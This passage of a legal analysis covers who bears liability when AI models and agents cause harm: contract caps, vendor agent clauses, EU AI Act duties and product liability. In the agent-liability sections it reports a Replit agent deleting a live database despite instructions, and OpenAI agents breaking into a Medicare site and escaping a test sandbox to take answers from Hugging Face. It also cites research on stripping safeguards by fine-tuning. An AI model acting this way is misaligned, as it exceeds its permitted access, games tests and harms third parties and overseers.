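German courts also review standard terms between businesses, and they are stricter. They generally reject terms that limit liability for gross negligence or personal injury. A supplier that breaches a central contractual duty through ordinary negligence usually can't cap its liability below the typical, foreseeable loss. If a clause limits liability more than the law allows, the court normally strikes out the whole clause instead of narrowing it, so the supplier loses its cap. Anthropic's clause has no exception for gross negligence and would probably fail this review.

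American courts are more willing to enforce caps between businesses, but they commonly refuse to protect a company that caused harm deliberately or through gross negligence. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract can limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract but not for wilful injury. The same court held in 2007 that an agreement generally cannot release someone from liability for future gross negligence, and New York's highest court reached a similar result in 1992 in a case about a fire-alarm company. These exceptions would not help the software firm if the provider's negligence was ordinary rather than gross.

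The English and German rules may not apply to the provider's contract. Under Anthropic's terms, Irish law governs contracts with customers in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, and disputes go to arbitration in Dublin. Irish law has no general reasonableness test for liability limits in service contracts between businesses. An English court can still apply the 1977 Act if a supplier chose foreign law mainly to avoid it. But these customers contract with Anthropic's Irish company, so Anthropic has an ordinary reason to choose Irish law.

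Local law will usually govern the software firm's contract with a local clinic. A German court could therefore strike out the firm's cap, leaving the firm liable to the clinic for the full $5 million, while the provider's cap remains in force. The firm would recover at most $300,000 from the provider, even though the provider's cap would probably have been invalid under German law too.

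## Usage policies and responsibility for what AI agents do

Model providers' usage policies also affect who pays for harm. They ban some uses of a model and attach conditions to others, for both customers and their users. The policies have a safety purpose, but a customer that breaks them can lose money and legal protection, and may recover less from the provider.

### What a breach costs the customer

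Anthropic makes its usage policy part of the contract. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must help Anthropic check how the customer uses the service. If Anthropic reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the policy, it can suspend access without compensating the customer for lost business. A customer that breaches the policy can also lose Anthropic's protection against copyright claims and may have to defend Anthropic in court.

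Suppose a receptionist at one clinic finds that the note-taking product will write any text, and uses it to write scam e-mails. Anthropic could cut off the software firm, and every other clinic would lose the product too. So the firm has a strong reason to limit what users can type and to watch for abuse. This is sensible because the firm, unlike Anthropic, knows its clinics. But the penalty is crude, because a firm can lose access even if it screened its users well.

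Some vendors pass these policies on to their own customers. Docker, whose tools developers use to package and run software, requires customers to follow the policy of each company that supplies models for its AI features. A business can therefore be bound by rules it had no chance to negotiate. The rules can also change. Anthropic can revise its terms on 30 days' notice, so a firm whose product relies on a permitted use might have a month to redesign it or bear the risk itself.

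### Useful warnings and bans on expected uses

A usage rule improves safety when it gives customers information they lack and can easily act on. For example, OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare and forbids customers to use it to analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. A hospital can't easily find out how well the model reads heart traces, but OpenAI can test this. The hospital can easily follow the rule because it has other tools for reading them. If it ignores the rule and a patient is harmed as a result, it makes sense for the hospital to pay.

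OpenAI's general statement that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment is much less helpful. Its healthcare terms refer to decisions about patients, so OpenAI clearly expects clinicians to use the product while treating people. The statement may have a regulatory purpose, because whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. The healthcare terms also require users to verify the information and not rely "primarily or solely" on the output, which is good practice, but neither term helps a doctor decide which answers to distrust.

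The terms for financial services have the same weakness. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Financial Services for information only, warns that its data may be inaccurate, delayed or outdated, and leaves users responsible for their decisions. A professional investor can check a share price in seconds, so some responsibility belongs with the user. But OpenAI is better placed to show how old each price is, and a date beside each price would prevent more mistakes than a general warning.

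Other rules forbid things that customers are almost certain to do. Docker's customers may not use its services as the basis for systems that involve "mission-critical business operations", although many companies run their main products on software packaged with Docker. Splunk (2026), which sells software for monitoring computer systems, bans using its AI features where a failure could cause death or serious injury. Hospitals need monitoring tools to keep their computers running, and a missed fault could delay treatment. If a patient then sued, the hospital would have to defend Splunk even against a claim that Splunk had been negligent.

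A ban that customers ignore shifts the loss to them without reducing the danger. If the provider in the clinic case banned medical use but kept selling to the software firm, the model would garble doses as often as before, and the provider would have less reason to make its fix because the firm would indemnify it. A provider that hosts its model and wants to enforce a ban can look for medical requests and refuse them. If it sees such requests for months and keeps charging for them, the ban probably exists to protect the provider.

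### Contract terms for acts nobody asked for

Usage rules work best when a person decides how the model is used. An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself, which might include running code, sending messages or buying things. It can therefore take actions that nobody chose.

Under OpenAI's service terms of November 2026, users decide what "access, authority, and instructions" to give its agentic features, and they are responsible for the actions those features take on their behalf. They must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. Unlike the precautions that Microsoft requires for its copyright cover, this oversight doesn't protect users, who are responsible for the agent's mistakes even if they supervise it perfectly.

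OpenAI similarly makes people who build custom versions of ChatGPT "solely responsible" for their instructions and for any output based on them. This is reasonable for bad instructions, which only the builder can rewrite. But nearly every answer from a custom version is based partly on its instructions, so the builder may also be responsible for false information that the model generates.

A user could argue, from the words "on your behalf" in the agent clause, that an agent told to book a flight was not acting on the user's behalf when it cancelled a hotel. Docker's agreement of August 2026 rules out that argument by making the customer responsible for an agent's actions "as if Customer had performed them directly", whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. The customer must also indemnify Docker against claims over those actions. The agreement caps Docker's liability at a year's fees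 but sets no cap for the customer.

Docker's sandbox, a restricted environment for running software, lets customers protect themselves by deciding which files and networks an agent can reach. A customer that gives an agent access to everything is usually the cheapest cost avoider. But the customer's indemnity also covers what an agent does inside the sandbox, with no exception for flaws in the sandbox, which only Docker can repair.

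Splunk divides the risk more carefully. It accepts liability for losses arising directly from a "material defect" in its agentic features, from its gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or from a breach of its express obligations. Customers are responsible for configuring the features and for using the controls that let a person approve or reject an action. This division roughly matches what each party can change. However, Splunk says that inaccuracy in another company's model "shall not be considered a material defect". If such a model misreads an instruction and shuts down the wrong server, the customer bears the loss, although Splunk chose the model.

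Terms like these are spreading. Sumo Logic, another monitoring company, requires customers to keep "ultimate human decision-making authority" over actions based on its AI's output. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* lists more examples, including ElevenLabs, which disclaims liability for the outside models it uses to generate images and video. PromptArmor sells a service that tracks such changes, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming, but the terms from Docker and Splunk support its main point.

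### Banks and their customers' agents

A bank, by contrast, has to deal with agents that somebody else made. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make anyone who uses or enables an agent on the bank's systems responsible for the agent's errors, even if it "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". This is stricter than the usual rule for human agents. A person who appoints a human agent is generally bound only by acts that the agent had, or appeared to have, authority to perform.

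The bank has a better argument against liability than Docker, since it didn't build or choose the agent. But it can prevent some losses cheaply. If a customer's agent misreads an invoice and tries to pay $50,000 instead of $5,000, the bank could hold the payment until the customer confirms it, as banks already do with suspicious transfers. A bank that never pays for such errors has less reason to extend those checks to agents.

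OpenAI tells users to monitor their accounts and to raise payment errors with their bank. A bank with terms like JPMorgan Chase's can refuse to cover the loss, leaving it with the user. American law limits what consumers can lose through unauthorized electronic transfers, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. But the protection generally excludes payments made by a person the consumer gave access to, at least until the consumer tells the bank to stop allowing them. Courts haven't settled whether an AI agent counts as such a person. Businesses have weaker protection than consumers.

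JPMorgan Chase also requires agents to answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. PromptArmor objects that nobody can guarantee this, because a language model's answers vary. The bank's requirement that agents label their traffic is more reasonable, since ordinary software can add the label every time. The user depends on the model provider for honest answers but can arrange the labeling.

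### How much the user can prevent

Suppose the software firm adds an agent that manages a clinic's appointments and takes 50,000 actions a year. Once in every 100,000 actions, it does something harmful that nobody asked for, such as cancelling an urgent scan, and the average harm is $40,000. The expected harm is therefore $20,000 a year. Checking an action costs the clinic $1 and, for simplicity, always catches the mistake.

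| Precaution | Who can take it | Yearly cost per clinic | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Clinic | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Approve only the 2,000 cancellations | Clinic | $2,000 | $15,000 |
| Train the model better, once the clinic approves cancellations | Model provider | $2,000 | $4,000 |

If the clinic bears the loss, it will review cancellations itself and let the agent do the rest, which is the right choice. A contract requiring it to review everything would achieve little, because the clinic would save money by ignoring the rule. The provider should also improve the model, since a $2 million project, or $2,000 per clinic, would prevent $4 million of harm a year across 1,000 clinics. But if the contracts leave every loss with the clinics, the provider's only reason to do this is to protect its reputation.

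The user can therefore do a lot to limit what an agent can damage, but very little to reduce how often it misbehaves. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. Replit then began automatically separating test databases from live ones, a safeguard that was easier for Replit to build than for each customer.

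A better clause would make customers pay for agent actions they could have blocked with the available settings, and make the vendor pay when a properly restricted agent still causes harm. Splunk's terms are the closest to this, and would be closer if they covered errors by the models Splunk selects. The vendor could then try to recover its losses from the model provider, though the provider's liability cap might rule out most of that recovery.

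### When the provider runs the agent

In 2026, OpenAI was running its own agents for research when they broke into other organisations' computers. Neither of the two best-known incidents involved a deploying business.

The first happened in Australia on 19 June. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It told the government on 10 September by e-mailing an inbox for tips from the public.

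The delay also matters for customers because OpenAI expects them, under its terms, to review their agents' actions. A small clinic would have to do what OpenAI itself failed to do for weeks. In Coker's (2026) *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, the security researcher Ax Sharma argues that if OpenAI couldn't see what its own agent was doing, businesses should assume they can't see what their agents are doing without dedicated monitoring.

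The second incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for the public to measure the models' full ability. Hugging Face found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agent was responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, another technology company, also said OpenAI's agent had gained access.

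In both cases, OpenAI trained the model, gave it instructions, set its limits and was supposed to supervise it. OpenAI's agent clause makes users responsible because they control an agent's access and instructions, and here OpenAI was the user. No customer was involved who could indemnify OpenAI or share the blame.

OpenAI also had a way to catch the second incident. It concludes in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the models' behaviour as unsafe. Blocking the models would have spoiled the test, but OpenAI could perhaps have used the guardrails only to alert its staff. It has since tightened its controls and acknowledges that this slows its research. If OpenAI has to pay for the damage its tests do to others, it has good reason to weigh that damage against the delay.

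One company controls nearly every precaution apart from the victims' own security, so this should be an easy case for liability law. Shavell's analysis suggests that strict liability would lead such a company to take the right care and run the right number of risky tests. But the company pays only if victims discover who harmed them. Suppose a test would cause $1 million of harm, and a $400,000 precaution would prevent it. If victims trace only one break-in in four to the company, it expects to pay $250,000, so it skips the precaution. Hugging Face detected its intruder but couldn't identify it, and Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, learned of its break-in from OpenAI.

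A duty to report incidents would therefore make liability much more effective. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted 18 recommendations in November, including one to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines and legal protection for companies that disclose incidents. The government also plans a new regulator that can impose significant penalties. The AI researcher Toby Walsh objects that AI companies are so wealthy that it is almost impossible to fine them enough. But a fine doesn't have to threaten the whole company. In the example, the precaution would be worth buying if the company were fined just over $600,000, on top of damages, each time someone traced a break-in to it.

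OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident. Hacking offences usually require intent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. Australia is considering a new offence that would apply when a company develops a model that behaves harmfully and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". As Bot Mutiny describes it, the offence would depend on who developed the model rather than who was running it, so it could also apply when a customer's agent causes the harm. A developer couldn't use its contract to pass a conviction on to the customer. Courts would have to decide what steps a developer can reasonably take when the customer sets the agent's permissions.

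## Duties of model providers and downstream firms under the EU AI Act

Australia's proposed offence would apply to whoever developed a model, and the European Union's AI Act already places some duties on companies that train models. It places others on firms that build products with those models, and a few on the businesses that use the products. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties start on different dates, and amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the heaviest ones.

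The Act classes the clinic as a deployer, the company that trained the model as the provider of the model, and the software firm that built on it as the provider of the system. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company that trained the model keeps the duties for it, and the software firm takes on those for the system.

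Most duties on the software firm and the clinic apply only if the product is "high-risk". A product can qualify if its purpose is on the Act's list, which includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. It can also qualify if existing EU product law requires an outside body to check it, as with many medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

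Drafting consultation notes is not on the list, so the software firm's product would be high-risk only as a medical device. Whether it is one depends largely on what the firm intends it to do. A product that suggests doses is almost certainly a medical device, but one that only writes down what the doctor said may not be, even though a wrong dose in its notes can injure the patient just as badly.

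| Party | Duties whatever the product is for | Further duties if it is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model, inform integrators, respect copyright, summarize the training data | Agree in writing what help it will give the software firm |
| Software firm | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI, mark generated content | Manage risks, test accuracy, pass an assessment before sale, monitor the product, report serious incidents |
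| Clinic | Disclose a few uses, such as deepfakes | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the product, keep its logs |

### What model providers must tell their customers

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the duties of every model provider. The provider must keep technical documentation, including its test results, and show it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. It must give firms that integrate the model into their own AI systems enough information to have a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, though it can protect its trade secrets.

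The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum that integrators must receive, including the tasks the model is meant for, the usage policy, the number of parameters, the maximum length of inputs and the origin of the training data. Test results are not on the list, so a provider could cover every item without telling the software firm that its model sometimes copies the wrong number. But the general duty goes further, and a provider that knew about the flaw and left it out would struggle to argue that its customers understood the model's limitations.

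In the earlier example, the software firm underestimated the risk of injury, so it valued the provider's fix at $5,000 a year instead of $25,000. Disclosing an error rate from the provider's own tests could correct that mistake at almost no cost. But a provider that discloses the flaw without fixing it still complies with Article 53, so the article gives it no direct reason to spend $20,000 on the fix.

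Some suppliers have no duty to provide information under Article 53. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. But its guidelines exclude a model that can only transcribe speech, even if its training took ten times as many operations. The software firm might well use one model to transcribe the consultation and another to write the note. If the transcription model transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", its supplier had no duty under Article 53 to warn anyone about such errors.

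Providers of free, open-source models don't have to supply the documentation either, unless the model poses systemic risk, but they still have the copyright duties. The exemption is easier to justify because a firm that downloads a model can test it as much as it likes, and the provider must publish details of the model's design and use to qualify.

A provider outside Europe can also avoid these duties by clearly barring customers from using its model in the EU. If the software firm obtained such a model abroad and sold its product in the EU anyway, the Commission would treat the firm as the model's provider. The firm would then have to document a training process it knows almost nothing about. This rule gives integrators a good reason to read the model's terms, but it doesn't make the model's flaws easier for them to repair.

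### Extra duties for the most advanced models

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or the provider learns that it will. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties continue for as long as the model is in use.

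A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk. The Commission won't accept the provider's safeguards as support for this argument, because it regards them as a way to manage the risk rather than evidence that there isn't one.

Article 55 deals with systemic risks, which include foreseeable harm to public health that can spread through the supply chain. The risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A flaw that garbles doses in hundreds of medical products could cause such harm, but it fits this definition poorly because much weaker models also get numbers wrong. Article 55 fits dangers such as help with cyberattacks much better, and model providers are also best placed to reduce those dangers.

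### What the software firm and the clinic must do themselves

If the note-taking product is high-risk, the software firm must manage the product's risks throughout its life, including those from foreseeable misuse. The product must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and automatically log its operation. The firm must also monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. These duties should push the firm towards its $30,000 precaution, because a regulator could reasonably ask why a product that records doses has no check for unusual ones.

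The clinic must use the product as instructed and have it overseen by people with the training and authority to do so. If the clinic notices a serious danger, it must stop using the product and tell the software firm. These duties suit the clinic because only it can make sure a doctor reads each note.

The accuracy standard applies to the finished product, and Article 53 sets no equivalent for the model. If a regulator looked only at the software firm's error rate, the provider would therefore have little reason to improve the model, much as Laufer and colleagues warn.

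### How a customer takes over the provider's duties

The Act's duties can move to another company after a product goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways a distributor, deployer or other firm can become the provider of a high-risk system.

The simplest way for a downstream firm to become a provider under the Act is to rebrand a high-risk AI system. A hospital group that puts its own name on such a system becomes its provider, although its contract with the original maker can allocate the duties differently.

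A business can also become the provider of a high-risk product by substantially modifying it, which means making a change that the original assessment didn't anticipate and that affects the product's purpose or its compliance with the Act. A hospital that retrained a high-risk dosing tool for adults so that it also worked for children would probably become the provider of the modified tool.

A firm can also become the provider without changing any code, by giving an ordinary product a high-risk purpose. Suppose a hospital uses the note-taking product to rank emergency patients by urgency, a use on the Act's high-risk list. The product becomes high-risk, and the hospital has to manage its risks, test it and have its compliance assessed. The software firm is no longer the provider for the hospital's version but remains the provider for all its other customers.

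The software firm must still help the hospital. Since the July 2026 amendments, Article 25 has expressly required the firm to give the hospital enough technical documentation and access for testing, and to disclose known limitations and failures. This divides the work well because the hospital chose the new use and the software firm knows how the product tends to fail.

However, a large exception frees the software firm from having to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in its terms is enough. If the hospital ignores a genuine warning, it's reasonable to leave the hospital with the work. But Article 25 doesn't address the case where the software firm sees the hospital ranking patients and keeps charging for the product.

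It's often unclear whether a use is high-risk. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose assistant. The tool ranks applicants, so the company is clearly the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether the company would be one if it gave the assistant to all its staff and a recruiter used it to summarize CVs before ranking the applicants by hand. If so, many ordinary employers would have a provider's duties. AI agents make the question harder, because an agent might start comparing applicants without anyone having decided to use it for recruitment.

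The original provider has some control over what counts as a substantial modification. Schnurr points out that the provider can describe many future changes in its first assessment, so that fewer of them require a new assessment later. For example, the provider might cover a switch to a newer foundation model. This saves work, but it is safe only if the provider also plans to test the new model properly.

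Schnurr also describes a risk that these rules largely do not cover. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and another uses that score to set how sensitive its alarms are after surgery. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms now receive scores unlike those their maker tested, so they may work less well even though nobody changed them. No vendor has made a substantial modification, and no duties shift to another party. The hospital is probably the cheapest cost avoider here because it alone knows how the systems fit together, but it needs each vendor to tell it about updates.

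### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

Article 25 covers AI systems, but firms also modify the models inside them. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a model after another firm has fine-tuned it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 fill this gap by treating a firm that modifies a model as a model provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

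A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Suppose the software firm downloads a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The firm fine-tunes the model on three passes through 100,000 clinical notes of about 1,000 tokens each. A second company instead trains the same model on 6 trillion tokens of medical and scientific text.

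| | Software firm | Medical-model company |
|---|---|---|
| Additional training | 300 million tokens | 6 trillion tokens |
| Additional operations | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Share of the original | 0.002% | 40% |
| Becomes a model provider? | No | Yes |

The software firm would have to do nearly 17,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. The medical-model company crosses it, but its duties cover only what it changed. It has to document the extra training, adopt a copyright policy for the new data and publish a summary of that data. If the original model had posed systemic risk, the company would also have taken on the Article 55 duties.

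According to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* page states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

A modifier that can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train has to use a fixed threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations. If a leading model took 10²⁶ operations to train, a modifier that knows this can use up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations without becoming a provider, while one that has to use the fixed threshold can use only a tenth of that. A model provider that keeps its training compute secret can therefore increase the burden on its customers.

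The main criticism is that fine-tuning can make a model much more dangerous with very little computing. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on just ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken the safeguards by accident. The software firm might therefore weaken its model's safeguards while training it to write better notes.

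The guidelines leave the Commission some room to respond, because the one-third figure is only indicative and a model that has lost its safeguards may well pose a significantly different systemic risk. Under the guidelines, who counts as having modified a model may also depend on who controls its weights, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through the provider's own service. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI held the weights and could have screened the training examples, so it would make sense to hold OpenAI responsible. With a downloaded model, only the fine-tuner has that control, and a fine-tuner that stays below the threshold has no duties as a model provider.

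A low threshold would require thousands of small firms that fine-tune models on things like customer e-mails to document their work as model providers, which would prevent little harm. It would be better to require firms that supply fine-tuned models to others to repeat a standard set of safety tests. The tests would catch accidental damage to safeguards fairly cheaply. They would not stop someone who removes safeguards on purpose, but neither would a duty to write documentation.

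### Written agreements with suppliers

A firm that makes a high-risk product often needs more from its suppliers than Annex XII guarantees. Article 25(4) therefore requires the firm and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the firm will receive. Since July 2026 the text has expressly included suppliers of AI models. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

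Schnurr (2026) suggests in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that under these agreements, a supplier might disclose how accurate its model is, how it measured this, and what makes the model perform worse. The last item could be the most valuable to the software firm. If the provider disclosed that its model tends to copy the most recent number in a conversation, the firm could rewrite its prompt in minutes and prevent some wrong doses.

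Schnurr also proposes that suppliers report serious incidents in other products that use the same model. The software firm might see one wrong dose and assume it was bad luck, while the provider might have heard of five. The Act requires the maker of a high-risk product to investigate serious incidents, but it creates no separate duty for suppliers to help. The software firm should therefore have the supplier agree in the contract to help with investigations, before any incident occurs.

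That may be difficult for a small customer. The law can require the provider to sign an agreement, but the provider will normally write the first draft. Standard terms from the AI Office would help the software firm more than they would help a hospital group with its own lawyers.

Many firms also have no contract with the company that trained their model, because they buy access through a cloud service. Read literally, Article 25(4) calls for an agreement between the product's maker and each of its suppliers. Schnurr considers this unworkable for long supply chains, especially when an AI agent contacts outside websites while running. The product's maker may not know all its suppliers, and a website's owner may not know that a medical product is using the site.

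The proposed solution is to pass requests along existing contracts. The software firm would ask the cloud company, which would ask the model provider. This requires far fewer agreements, but the software firm gets an answer only if the cloud company has secured the same help from the model provider. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) says little about such requests further up the chain.

The paper would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk product, and let them decline requests that are not tied to a specific legal duty. These limits would protect a website owner from having to answer large numbers of questions. They would also suit large technology companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series. A model provider that sells through a cloud company would have no direct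 duty to the software firm under Article 25(4), though Article 53 would still apply.

Schnurr makes the better suggestion that prohibiting high-risk uses should normally release a supplier from the duty, but not if it advertised its model for such uses or knowingly accepted one. The same condition would improve the exception for software makers, which currently lets them avoid helping a hospital by adding one sentence to their terms.

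### Which duties already apply

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses on the Act's list |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

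The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission had wanted to link their start to the availability of technical standards, but the Parliament and member states chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, the rules on labelling AI-generated content still started in August 2026, but providers got four more months to add machine-readable marks to the output of existing systems.

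If the note-taking product is a medical device, the software firm's high-risk duties under the Act won't start until August 2028. Until then, medical device law applies, and the model provider's duty to inform the software firm is the part of the AI Act most likely to help prevent a wrong dose.

National authorities will supervise most high-risk products, but many were slow to prepare. The EU's 27 member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would serve as their contact point, but 高 reports that only eight had done so by March 2026.

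### How the Commission enforces the rules for models

The Commission enforces the rules for model providers. It can demand documents, test a model and order changes. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September a Commission spokesman said it could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)).

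The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and so saw the process from their side. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, and *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that there were more than thirty recipients. The requests went to companies that supply models, not to small firms that build on them.

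OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about agents that broke into other organizations' systems, including OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

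Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers incidents such as the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its main training run, and providers should manage systemic risks from then on. If the exemption applied, providers would have fewer duties during tests in which they had deliberately switched off safeguards.

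The Commission also depends heavily on what providers tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the EU needs to be able to check companies' claims about their computing and test results. This also matters for the one-third rule, because a firm that modifies a model calculates its own share.

Downstream firms can help with some of this checking by using a channel the AI Office has opened for reporting model providers that, for example, supply poor documentation. Reporting costs the software firm much less than a lawsuit, but the firm may still hesitate to report a provider if its only product depends on that provider's model.

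### Fines that do not compensate the patient

A model provider with a yearly turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, about a thousand times what the software firm could recover under its contract. The provider therefore has a strong reason to meet its duties under the Act. A patient can complain to the authorities about a suspected breach, but the Act gives victims no general right to damages. The patient has to sue for compensation under national law, including the rules that implement the revised Product Liability Directive.

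The Commission's guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law. A firm that fine-tunes a model with 0.002% of the computing power used to train the original has none of a model provider's duties under the AI Act, but it can still be liable if the fine-tuning causes the wrong dose.

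## Liability for defective software and components in the European Union

In the EU, the patient's most promising claim is for a defective product. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces rules from 1985 under which lawyers argued about whether software was a product. The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market, or first go into use there, after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on the 9th under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

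Products already on sale stay under the old rules, but a large enough change makes a product count as new. If the software firm launched its product in 2025 and switches to another foundation model in 2027, the patient could argue that the new rules apply.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026, and some are late. Germany passed its law on 8 October, but Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would start on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

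The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A patient in Vienna might have to rely on Austria's 1988 law, or sue the Austrian government for missing the deadline. If the clinic is in Munich instead, Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

### Software and models as products

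Article 4 counts software as a product, and the preamble says this applies whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The company that develops the software is its manufacturer, so the software firm is liable if a defect in its note-taking product injured the patient, however careful the firm was. The patient can't claim against the clinic under the directive, because the clinic only uses the product, but can still sue it for negligence under German law. Only people, not companies, can claim for their own losses under the directive, although a health insurer that has paid for the patient's treatment may be able to take over that part of the claim.

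The software firm might object that the harm came from information, which the preamble to the European Union's directive excludes from the definition of a product, giving the content of an e-book as an example. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader of an Austrian newspaper whose health column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

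A wrong dose given by software resembles the wrong treatment time in the newspaper's advice. But a columnist wrote that advice, whereas the software produced the error by running, and the preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". The patient therefore has the better argument, though the Court of Justice may need to settle the point in another ruling.

The model is almost certainly a component of the note-taking product. Article 4 defines a component as any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product or connected to it. Components include "related services", which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The product can't write notes without the model, so a hosted model qualifies whether a court calls it software or a service. The preamble mentions providers of AI systems but not providers of models, though Hacker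 and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, read the directive as covering both.

Article 8 makes the provider liable if a defect in its model made the note-taking product defective. The software firm is also liable for defects in the model, because it chose to build the model into its product. If the provider is based outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

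### Proving that the product was defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong dose doesn't by itself prove a defect, because no language model is perfect. The court has to decide how safe the public can expect a medical product to be, given its foreseeable uses and the people it is for.

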